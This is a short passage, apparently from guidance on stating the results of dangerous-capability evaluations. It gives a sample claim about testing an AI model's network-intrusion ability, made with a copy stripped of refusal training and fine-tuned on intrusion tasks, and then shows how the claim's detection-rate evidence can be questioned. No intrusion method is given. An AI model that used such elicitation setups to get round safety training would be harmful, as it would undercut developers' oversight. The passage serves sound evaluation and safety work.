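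> In September 2026, we tested checkpoint 41 of Model M, which the developer plans to offer only through its own servers. We used a copy without refusal training, fine-tuned it on solved intrusion tasks, and gave it a command line and internet access inside an isolated test environment. On harmless tasks of similar difficulty, this copy did at least as well as the version planned for release. We made 299 fresh runs against one simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. No run reached the protected database, and none completed more than 11 of the 32 steps. We conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate on this network, under these conditions, is below 1% per run. The same procedure revealed the ability in nine of ten control models that had it. Our conclusion does not cover other networks, further fine-tuning or stolen weights. It expires on 31 December 2026,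 or earlier if the developer changes the weights or tools, or if anyone reports a run that completes more than 20 steps.

A reader can question each part of this statement separately. For example, finding the ability in nine of ten control models is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 61%. If that rate is too low for the decision, the evaluators need to test more control models before anyone relies on the claim.
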